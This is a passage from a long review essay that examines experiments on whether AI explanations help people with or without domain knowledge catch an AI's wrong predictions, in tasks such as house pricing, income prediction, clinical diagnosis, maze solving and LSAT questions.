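The three conditions differed in access to knowledge, so comparing them shows how knowledge affects reliance on the assistant, but not whether knowledge made the explanations more useful. Participants may have read the experts' material, formed their own view of the loan and ignored the explanations. Testing this would require two more groups, one with the knowledge and one without, whose assistant gave no explanations.

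Giving people expert advice may also encourage them to question the AI, whatever the advice contains. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. Those officers presumably had relevant knowledge already, so beginners might respond differently. Still, a teaching experiment needs a control group that receives equally long material on an irrelevant topic, to separate the effect of learning about loans from the effect of being encouraged to question the AI.

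### Missing facts and missing knowledge

A person can be poorly placed to judge a house price because they lack either a fact about the house or domain knowledge. A surveyor who hasn't been told the floor area understands housing but is missing a fact about this house. A newcomer to the country who knows that the floor area is 120 square metres, but doesn't know what a square metre costs there, lacks domain knowledge. In the notation of Chen, Feng and colleagues, the surveyor is missing part of X, the recorded details of the house, while the newcomer has a poor version of f, the relation between those details and the true answer.

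Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, withheld facts. They recruited 236 participants online to estimate prices in a synthetic dataset modelled on the Dutch housing market. One group saw no explanations, another saw scores for the weight of each input, and the other two saw counterfactual explanations showing what would have lowered the model's estimate by €50,000. A *point* counterfactual gives one value for each input that has to change, such as a living area of 104 square metres instead of 120. An *interval* counterfactual gives a range, such as 100 to 108 square metres.

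The experiment had three stages:

1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's estimate and any explanation, gave their own estimate and then learned the true price.
2. In another 20, they saw only the house and estimated both its price and what the model would predict. Afterwards they saw the answers and any explanation.
3. In the last 30, they saw a house and chose whether to let the model estimate its price or do it themselves. They got no feedback. In half of these trials, the researchers hid three of the ten inputs.

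In the first stage, people shown interval counterfactuals gave more accurate estimates than the control group. The other explanations produced no significant improvement, although point counterfactuals came close (p = 0.079). The differences between types of explanation were not significant. In the second stage, when the explanations appeared only after people had answered, no group was better than the control group at estimating prices or predicting the model.

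In the third stage, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group when all ten inputs were visible. When three were hidden, none of the explanation groups differed significantly from the control group, and every group chose the model in more than half of the trials. Errors tended to be larger when participants relied on themselves instead of following the model, and also when inputs were hidden.

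This design comes close to testing the claim, because it varies both whether people see explanations and how much they are told about each house. But it withholds facts about the house rather than knowledge of housing. People who aren't told the year of construction still know that buyers pay more for some periods than others. They also have a good reason to defer to a model that may have the missing facts, as even an expert surveyor would.

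What a reader learns from an explanation also depends on which of the two kinds of ignorance they have. If the floor area is hidden and the explanation shows that it added €60,000 to the estimate, the reader learns that the house is probably large. The newcomer sees the same number but cannot tell whether it is too high. An explanation can therefore be most informative to people who lack facts and least informative to people who lack domain knowledge, so results about one group cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

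The third stage didn't test error detection either. Participants chose between themselves and the model without seeing the model's estimate, so they had no prediction to check. Choosing the model more often was mostly sensible, since it was usually more accurate, but it is little evidence of whether they could have recognised a bad estimate. Röber and colleagues did ask whether people had bought or seriously considered buying a house in the past five years, which is closer to domain knowledge, and adjusted for the answer. The adjustment shows that this experience doesn't account for the average effect of interval counterfactuals, but not whether experienced buyers benefited more.

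Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, withheld a fact from the AI instead. Participants predicted whether people in data from the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. For some participants, the model did not use marital status, its most important input, and the display marked it as extra information for the user. These participants were no less willing than the others to adopt the model's predictions (p = 0.792), and their final answers were not significantly more accurate than the model's. Marital status is a fact about the case, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as additional domain knowledge. It also gave participants little extra information. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, presumably because most of what it reveals about income was available from the other inputs.

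### Explaining why a strange reason is a good one

Teaching people a whole subject before they use an AI is often impractical. A system could instead explain, when people need it, why a cited reason supports the prediction. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tried this in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* with words that predict whether an Amazon review is positive or negative.

Some of these words predict the opposite of what a reader might expect. "Problems" predicts a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative one, because customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. A word's meaning for the prediction can also depend on the product: "minutes" predicts a positive review for car products, which install in minutes, and a negative one for pet products, which break in minutes.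 Anyone who reads English can understand these reasons once they know them, but few people would think of them on seeing a highlighted word.

Qu and colleagues built three displays to help. One was a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. Another listed 25 reviews of each kind, and the third listed common phrases that contained the word. They divided 300 people into six groups of 50, which saw no display, one of the three, or the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases. For each of four puzzling words, participants said which kind of review it predicted, listed situations in which someone might use it that way, and decided whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence.

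Without a display, people picked the right kind of review 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Combining the pie chart with reviews or phrases worked best overall. The pie chart alone made people more accurate and more willing to accept the word as evidence, but they did not find it more understandable or trustworthy than having no display. It also did not significantly improve their ability to describe how reviewers used the word, so they had learned that the word was predictive without learning why. Reviews or phrases alone did help people describe realistic uses.

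This kind of help should mainly reduce underreliance. In the earlier hypothetical example, the informed user found the reason suspicious in 12 of 30 wrong predictions and 7 of 70 right ones. If further explanation cleared up five of the seven doubts about right predictions and no others, 12 of the remaining 14 suspicions would be correct, or 86% instead of 63%. But if it also cleared up doubts about wrong predictions at the same rate, the user would suspect only three or four of the 30 errors, and the share of correct suspicions would stay at 63%.

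The experiment cannot distinguish these outcomes, because every word in the main task really was predictive. An AI should have treated each one as strong evidence, so a participant who believed whatever the displays suggested would have looked the same as one who understood. Qu and colleagues deliberately left out words that seem predictive only because of accidents in the training data. A user should reject those words as evidence, so a test of error detection would have to include both kinds.

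People may handle the mixture poorly. In a 2022 study that Qu and colleagues cite, researchers highlighted random words in reviews, and participants made up reasons why those words were predictive. People who can invent a reason for a random word may accept a ready-made one for a spurious word even more easily.

Qu and colleagues used a language model to estimate which associations people would find odd, with more encouraging results: its estimates correlated at 0.91 with participants' judgements of 600 words. A system could therefore predict fairly well which of its reasons will puzzle readers and explain those in more detail. But it is much harder to tell whether a reason is wrong than whether it looks strange, and a system that explained away every strange reason would remove one of the few warning signs its users have.

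### When the AI is also the teacher

A user who learns a subject from an AI may learn its mistakes too. The forest model described earlier wrongly treated an elevation of 3,200 metres as evidence against spruce or fir. A beginner who sees this in dozens of explanations may conclude that spruce and fir avoid high ground. The next time the model makes the mistake, its reason will look correct to them. This false belief could be worse than having no opinion if it leads the beginner to ignore a forester who disagrees.

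Gomez et al. (2023) point out that laypeople may be unable to tell which of an AI's recommendations are right when it knows more than they do. For the same reason, it is hard for them to judge whether a lesson from the AI is good. Bauer et al. (2023) note that earlier research had not considered how explanations might change users' mental models, the beliefs they use to interpret a task. Most experiments measure how people use an explanation in the case in front of them but don't test what they believe about the subject afterwards.

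The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how having the same knowledge as a model can limit a user, even when that knowledge is correct. Their participants, recruited online, were unlikely to know much about predicting incomes, so the researchers gave them 20 practice cases with feedback and a column of statistics. For each of a person's characteristics, the column showed how many out of ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000, such as five for executives and managers. The researchers calculated these figures from the model's training data.

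Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model. When they also saw how confident the model was, they adopted its predictions more often when it was confident, but their final answers became no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model tended to be wrong about the same cases, so users could do little to correct the model's errors.

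Accuracy alone does not determine how much a person's errors overlap with the model's. In 100 cases, a model that is 75% accurate makes 25 errors, and a person who is 65% accurate makes 35. If their errors are unrelated, the person will be right in about 16 of the 25 cases the model gets wrong. If the person is wrong wherever the model is, that number is zero, and if they are never wrong on the same case, it is 25. A lesson that raises someone's accuracy from 55% to 65% could therefore make them worse at catching the model's errors if it teaches them to make the same mistakes.

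In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues gave nine people the same statistics and feature contributions. These participants were no more likely to adopt the model's confident predictions than its less confident ones, and they were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. Comparisons between groups of nine can detect only very large effects, so this is weak evidence that explanations do not help people with some instruction. The experiment also lacked an uninstructed group, since all the participants had the statistics.

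A lesson's independence from the model depends much more on where its content comes from than on which screen it appears on. Dikmen's experiment embedded the domain knowledge in the assistant for some participants and showed it on a separate display for others. If the knowledge came from human experts in both conditions, it could contradict the model in both. Han and colleagues' butterfly lesson was also independent, since a monarch's markings do not depend on what any model has learned.

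Statistics and examples from the training data fall between independent knowledge and explanations of the model. They can help a user notice when the model conflicts with its data. For example, if the model treats executives as unlikely to earn more than $50,000 when half of the executives in the data do, a user who sees the column of statistics can spot the conflict. But these sources can't help a user spot errors in the data themselves. A model trained on incomes from 1994 will underestimate how many people earn more than $50,000 today, and so will a user who learned about incomes from the same census. The pie charts and sample reviews in Qu and colleagues' displays have the same limitation.

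Qu and colleagues mention a set of hospital data in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A chart of the training data would confirm the association, and a puzzled user might accept it. But if asthmatic patients survived because hospitals treated them sooner and more intensively, a model that predicted low risk for them would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide who could go home. To recognize the problem, a doctor would need to know something about how hospitals treat asthma that the data did not record.

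Feedback on true outcomes can restore some independence, because a learner can discover cases where the model's reasons were misleading. Participants in both the income and house-price experiments had such feedback while they practised. In medicine or lending, feedback may take months to arrive and is often incomplete. A lender that follows an AI's advice to refuse a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so a beginner who learns from the lender's records will see some of the AI's bad approvals but none of its bad refusals.

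## Errors missed by people who know the subject

An explanation that shows an AI's mistake can make people less likely to correct it, even when they know enough to see what is wrong. The best-known example comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a 2018 study of apartment prices by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The researchers recruited 3,800 people online in the United States for four experiments. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone who had a model's help saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and the model's estimate of its price. Some people had a *clear* model, which showed how many dollars it added or subtracted for each input. Others had a *black box*, which gave the estimate without these amounts. The researchers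 also varied whether the model used two of the eight facts or all of them. In the first experiment, they divided 1,250 people into five groups, one for each of these four versions and one with no model.

Both the two-input and the eight-input model added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had. To exploit this flaw, the researchers ended the first experiment with two unusual apartments. The first was the overpriced apartment described earlier, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms. The second, which they invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input model, which also added $1,000 per square foot, valued it at $638,000 more than a 788-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom.

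People don't need a surveyor's expertise to doubt that estimate. Participants without a model gave lower prices for both unusual apartments than participants who had one, and their prices for the real apartment were closer to its actual price. The participants therefore knew enough to do better than they did with the model's help.

People with a clear model could see the $350,000 on the screen, but they corrected the mistake less than people with a black box. On the three-bathroom apartment, their prices stayed closer to the model's estimate (p = 0.003). The result for the real apartment is harder to interpret. The clear and black-box groups did not differ detectably in how far they moved from the model's estimate, yet the clear groups' prices were much further from the true price. Since the estimate was far too high, prices further from the truth should usually be closer to the estimate.

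Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people deferred because New York prices were unfamiliar to them. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American prices. The clear model again made people less likely to correct the estimate for the three-bathroom apartment (p < 0.001).

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about a model, and later saw its estimate beside their own first price. This time the clear model did no detectable harm. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, tested whether participants had overlooked the odd layout. For the unusual apartments, half of them saw a red message that pointed out the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The message moved people further from the model's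 inflated estimates. The clear model again did harm among people who didn't see the message, but the researchers found no significant difference between clear and black-box models among those who did.

They tested the message on two invented apartments, and the evidence that it worked is stronger for one than for the other. With the message, the gap between clear and black-box models vanished on the apartment from the first experiment (p = 0.996), but some of it may have remained on an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.101). If the standard errors were similar with and without the message, the gap shrank by 2.6 standard errors on the first apartment but only 1.3 on the second.

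The message only directed people to two facts about the apartment that were already on the screen. It contained no new information about housing, so the problem had been that they were not paying attention to those facts.

### Posts and used cars

Almost any reader can recognize an insult. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked people to predict whether others would generally consider a social media post toxic. Participants saw an unreliable model's prediction, with or without an explanation of which parts of the post had influenced it. The explanations had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model, but they made the task less mentally demanding and somewhat changed which mistakes people made.

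Those two null results together say something about error detection. Suppose each post is either toxic or not, and the model is right on a share p of them. If A is people's accuracy and M is how often they agree with the model, then

error detection = ½ + (A − M) / [2(1 − p)]

In the invented example from the first section, this gives ½ + (0.66 − 0.84)/0.6, or 20%, which is the correct figure. If explanations change neither A nor M, they cannot change error detection. But a non-significant result does not show that nothing changed, and when p is high, small changes in A and M can hide a larger change in error detection. The participants also had to predict a consensus, and someone can be certain that a post is offensive and still be wrong about what most people think.

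The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, had more specific experience. All 240 had bought or assessed used cars, but the researchers excluded dealers and professional appraisers. Each person saw 16 listings from a German website and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. A language model gave them advice, which was wrong on four of the 16 listings according to three automotive experts.

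| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden (error detection) | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The d′ values are calculated from the two rates above them. Explanations made people accept correct advice more often (p = 0.007), while the small fall in error detection could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). With or without explanations, people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Across the whole experiment, about 32% of the advice they overrode was wrong, not much more than the 25% expected from overriding at random.

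People who rated themselves more familiar with used-car prices overrode wrong advice more often (p = 0.025). The estimate implies that someone one standard deviation above average in familiarity would have caught about 44% of the errors, compared with 40% for an average participant. But the more familiar participants made no more correct decisions overall (p = 0.766), which suggests they also overrode more of the right advice. The researchers used familiarity only as a control and did not test whether explanations helped the more familiar participants more, so the experiment does not estimate G(k) − G(u).

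Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same language model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

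### Clinicians and biased models

Buying a car gives a person only modest expertise, and medicine offers a harder test. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from AI models that were sometimes deliberately biased. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

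Each clinician used symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays to assess nine patients with acute respiratory failure. They made separate judgements about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for each patient. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a prediction from a standard or a biased model, and the last with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

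On their own, the clinicians made 73% of these judgements correctly. A standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, to about 77%. Biased predictions instead lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not offset this harm.

This experiment is one of the few that combine people who know the subject, wrong predictions for them to catch, and a control group that sees the predictions without explanations. It comes close to measuring G(k), the effect of explanations on error detection among people who know the subject, but it measured accuracy instead. It found no clear benefit from explanations.

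The result also fits poorly with the theory that explanations help most when people have partial knowledge. If clinicians know the answers to some yes-or-no questions and guess the rest, an accuracy of 73% implies that they know 46% of the answers. The simpler toy model predicts the largest gain, about 25 points, at almost exactly that level of knowledge. Either some wrong predictions came without a visibly flawed reason, or clinicians recognised such flaws less often than they knew the answer.

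In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, suggested why: clinicians have to understand what an explanation is meant to communicate. A doctor may know where pneumonia shows on an X-ray without knowing what it means when a computer marks part of the image. Understanding the marks takes knowledge of AI, which medical training does not supply.

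People who know a task well still miss an AI's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. It fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell. Explanations have not helped specialists much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not significant. These averages include both right and wrong predictions.

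### Thinking aloud

In 2023, Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with an AI, because final answers do not show why a knowledgeable person accepted a wrong prediction. Half predicted whether someone in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half predicted a person's occupation from a short online biography, choosing from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning.

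Everyone first judged 16 cases without the AI. They then saw the same cases in a different order with the AI's predictions, 10 of which were right and six wrong. Eight cases came with feature contributions, shown as a bar chart for incomes or coloured words for biographies. The other eight came with nearest-neighbour explanations, which showed two similar people from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the published counts.

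| | Alone | With feature contributions | With nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Incomes, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Professions, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Professions, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

With nearest-neighbour explanations, participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with 60% or 61% alone and 62.5% for the AI. With feature contributions, they were right more often than they were alone when the AI was right, but less often when it was wrong. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the predictions themselves may have caused part of that loss. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation does not have this problem.

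Participants showed more knowledge of professions than of incomes. They were right about 60% of professions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five, but their 61% on incomes was only a little better than a coin toss. The professions are therefore the better test of whether people who know the subject notice the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong about a profession that participants had earlier identified correctly, they gave the right answer again in 15 of 20 cases with nearest-neighbour explanations but in only 7 of 17 with feature contributions.

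Chen, Liao and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition in participants' comments, each of which could lead them to override the AI. The most direct was a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods are well paid and decided to ignore the prediction. Participants used a second kind, intuitions about the inputs, to look for faults in the explanation. For example, they might think age should count for more than education. When something suggested that a prediction was unreliable, participants drew on a third kind, about the limits of AI, such as its possible bias or its trouble with unusual cases.

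Feature contributions seem to have interfered with the first kind. Participants who saw them were more likely to say they had only a weak view of the answer. One said that the coloured words made them "think less", and another described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. Nearest neighbours appeared beside the case, so people could still read it first. They also gave people new facts. One participant learned from a neighbour that an organisation was connected with teaching and changed an answer from psychologist to teacher.

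The researchers also recorded whether the AI had been wrong about the neighbours themselves. Their counts suggest this explains most of the advantage. The table combines both tasks and covers only cases where the AI's prediction was wrong.

| What participants saw | Right alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | 31 of 78 (40%) | 16 of 78 (21%) |
| Two neighbours, AI wrong about both | 15 of 23 (65%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
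| Two neighbours, AI wrong about one or neither | 23 of 55 (42%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |

When the AI had misjudged both neighbours, people did better than they had alone. Otherwise, they did worse, by about as much with nearest-neighbour explanations as with feature contributions. Misjudging both neighbours was also a reliable sign that the AI's prediction was wrong, since it never happened when the prediction was right. With 26 participants, and only 23 judgements in the middle row, these figures are rough. But they suggest that examples helped mainly by showing the AI's failures on similar cases. Participants knew something about incomes and professions, but they could have read the most useful clue without that knowledge.

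### Why the knowledge went unused

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the cause, arguing that a screen full of weights can stop people from noticing that a case is odd. Pointing out the oddity in a red message helped, which supports this explanation. But if the amount of information were the problem, eight weights should have done much more harm than two. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on whether people corrected the mistakes, and in the fourth experiment the clear model did harm with only two inputs. Distraction seems a better description than overload, since a couple of weights or a few coloured words can be enough to draw someone's attention away from the case.

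Some people check the reasons for a wrong prediction and still accept them, because a reason can be plausible but wrong. In 18 cases, participants who thought aloud were right on their own but then followed a wrong prediction that came with feature contributions. In six of these, the participant agreed with the explanation, sometimes after considering only part of it. Knowing more about the subject might have helped participants find faults in some of those reasons, but not if the reasons were sound and the case was an exception.

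In eight of the 18 cases, participants said that they had only a weak view of the answer and deferred to the AI. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. These four cases are a problem for the idea that error detection depends on being able to judge the reasons, because the participants judged the reasons correctly but did not act on that judgment. Following the AI despite a bad reason can be sensible, since the earlier calculation showed that the prediction may still be more likely right than wrong, particularly if the AI is usually accurate. People may bring that habit to experiments like this one, where six of 16 predictions are wrong.

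It can also be a mistake to reject a prediction because of its explanation. When shown feature contributions, participants abandoned six of the 95 answers that both they and the AI had got right, mostly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of an input. When shown nearest neighbours, they abandoned none of 88 such answers.

Knowledge can even help people defend a wrong prediction. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant noticed the mismatch but supposed that the person was a professor of medicine. Someone who knew less about universities might have remained suspicious. The apartment estimates may have led people to reason the same way. A very high price for a one-bedroom apartment is less surprising when the display attributes $1,050,000 of it to three bathrooms than when it comes from a black box.

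Participants may also have learned to price apartments the way the model did. In a pilot for the third experiment, people gave their own price for each apartment before seeing the model's estimate. Those with the clear two-input model gave first prices that were closer to its estimates, presumably because they had picked up its rule from earlier apartments. A person who has come to value a bathroom at $350,000 will not find an estimate based on that figure strange.

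The simplest reason people miss errors is that they do not look for them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, published in 2023, in which people weighed the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. The finding that explanations made judging toxic posts less tiring could also mean that people checked less, though the explanations may have saved effort without making anyone careless.

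Inattention cannot explain all the missed errors, because researchers watched the participants who thought aloud and prompted them when they fell silent. These participants could still have been attending to the wrong things. If so, asking people for their own answer first should help, as it seems to have done with apartments in the third experiment. But the people judging incomes and professions also answered first, and they gave up many of their correct answers when shown feature contributions. One difference is that the apartment study reminded people of their first price when it showed them the model's. In the other study, participants often did not recognise the repeated cases or could not recall their answers. An earlier judgement may protect someone only if they have it in mind when the AI disagrees.

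### The pooled evidence

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of experiments comparing people who saw an AI's predictions with people who also saw explanations. In 11 comparisons with 999 observations, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The effect varied widely between studies, and the researchers estimate that the true effect in another study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

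Differences in domain knowledge might account for some of that spread, but Schemmer and colleagues did not test this, because they divided the experiments only by type of data, such as text or tables. They also counted displays of the AI's confidence or certainty as explanations, although these give no reason for a prediction. They pooled accuracy, which can hide a loss in error detection.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The researchers tested the presence of an explanation and the type of participant separately, and neither significantly affected the results.

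Neither meta-analysis tested whether domain knowledge changes the effect of explanations. The closest factor in either one is type of participant, which is only a rough measure of domain knowledge. Doctors and online workers usually appear in different experiments with different tasks, and a doctor has no special knowledge of hotel reviews. More importantly, the weaker version of the claim, that knowledge makes explanations more useful, is about how knowledge and explanations interact. Explanations could help experts and hurt beginners by the same amount, and testing each factor separately would miss this if the two groups were equally accurate on average. Vaccaro and colleagues expected some of their factors to interact but had too few studies to detect it.

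The benefit of combining people with AI depended on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks.

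| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Always choosing the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column shows what people could have achieved if their errors were unrelated to the AI's and they always knew which answer to believe. They came close with birds, but with hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every prediction. The comparison itself produces some of this difference, because people who are usually wrong when they disagree with an AI have more chances to replace its correct answers with wrong ones. But the difference is also consistent with the idea that knowledge of a subject helps people catch errors mainly by giving them a good answer of their own, which they can use whether or not the AI provides an explanation.

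## Explanations that can be checked without knowing the subject

If an explanation helped people catch an AI's errors in a subject they don't know, it would disprove the claim that explanations are useless without domain knowledge. Possible examples include a demonstration people can follow step by step, a source they can read, and pictures they can compare.

### Tracing a path through a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes partly because solving one takes no domain knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the AI. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a highlighted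 path to that exit. The path was valid when the AI was right and went through a wall when it was wrong.

The researchers expected explanations to reduce overreliance only when checking them took much less effort than solving the task, so they varied how much effort each took. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. The researchers either highlighted the path or wrote it out beside the maze as a list of directions ("left, left, up"). Both versions contain the same information, but readers have to trace the list through the maze.

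The first experiment, with 340 people, compared highlighted paths with recommendations alone. The published estimates appear to be differences in log odds, which convert as follows:

| Maze | Odds of accepting a wrong recommendation, divided by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| 25 × 25 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| 50 × 50 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |

Highlighted paths clearly helped in the largest mazes, and a later experiment with 114 people replicated that result. Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that explanations made no difference in the smallest mazes, but the interval for that difference is wide enough to include the 5.7 found in the largest mazes.

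There is still good reason to expect explanations to help less in small mazes. The researchers kept only small mazes that all six people in a preliminary test had solved, so participants needed little help. Larger mazes are harder to solve, but anyone who looks can see that a path crosses a wall. In the earlier toy model, as mazes grow, the chance of recognising a flaw stays near 1 while the chance of catching the error unaided falls, so an explanation can help more.

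Written directions gave no such benefit. In both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about five times as high with directions as with a highlighted path, and no different from the odds with the recommendation alone. The researchers recruited the people who saw directions later, so assignment to that display was not random. In the experiment with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents cut the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation by a factor of about 2.5. These participants knew everything they needed to check the AI, but whether they did so depended on how much work it took and how much they could earn.

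Two further displays made the flaw more obvious. One stopped the path at the wall, and the other turned it blue from that point on. None of the 15 people who saw the blue paths accepted a wrong recommendation, although they made only about 45 judgements of wrong recommendations in total. But software that can tell where its path crosses a wall could withhold the recommendation instead of relying on a user to find the mistake.

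The mazes also leave out the two difficulties that Fok and Weld consider most common. No wrong recommendation came with a plausible path, and no right one came with a bad path. The participants also had all the knowledge the mazes required, since they all understood what a wall is. The experiments therefore show that people can check an AI without specialist training, but a subject that some people know much better than others would provide a stronger counterexample.

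### Arguments about logic questions

The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, includes logic questions that require careful reading but no knowledge of law. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used ten of them in an experiment with four groups of 20 university students, who earned money for each correct answer. Each question had four options, and the AI answered four of the ten incorrectly.

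| What students saw | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more right predictions and also corrected more wrong ones. If the explanations had only made them more willing to accept predictions, they should have corrected fewer wrong ones. These students were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

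Correcting a wrong prediction is harder than noticing that it is wrong, because a student who rejects one of four options still has to choose among the other three. Students who saw only the prediction rejected 37.5% of the correct predictions, so they probably also rejected many of the wrong ones and then picked another wrong option. The explanations may have helped students find the right answer more than they helped them notice the error. The paper reports only corrections, so the size of any gain in error detection is unknown.

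The evidence for more corrections is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the same test statistic for differences in corrections and in accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. The percentages correspond to 38 corrections out of 80 with the language model's explanations and 22 out of 80 with the prediction alone. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points if the judgements are independent, but they all concern the same four questions.

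The researchers asked the language model for a sentence or two about every answer option and showed students the result unedited. The explanations may have helped because students could compare the case for the recommended answer with the cases for the others. This fits Fok and Weld's conjecture about the maze with three exits, where users would need to see a route to each.

The paper's other task, abstract picture puzzles, had a different result. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver chooses which of eight options completes the pattern. Another 100 students solved ten puzzles each. Those working alone were right 24.6% of the time, and those with an AI's prediction were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, depending on what else they saw. Nothing shown alongside the prediction significantly improved accuracy. With a language model's explanation, students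 accepted 84.2% of right predictions but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. With a probability for each option, they accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The differences in corrections were not quite significant (p = 0.055), and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group, so some groups may have had harder errors to catch.

The researchers suggest that people had to translate verbal explanations of the picture puzzles back into shapes, while the LSAT questions and their explanations were both in words. The maze experiments support this, since written directions were much less useful than a highlighted path. But the explanations also differed in content. For the picture puzzles, the researchers had asked the model to justify only its best choice, so students had no explanation of the other seven options. The two tasks also used different models, and the probabilities were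 often spread across several options in the picture puzzles but very high on the LSAT questions, even when the AI was wrong.

Neither task depends on knowing a subject, so domain knowledge cannot explain the difference between them. An explanation can require no special knowledge and still be too awkward or one-sided to check. The students all came from science and engineering courses, and people with less practice in formal reasoning might find the LSAT explanations harder to judge.

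### Looking up the answer

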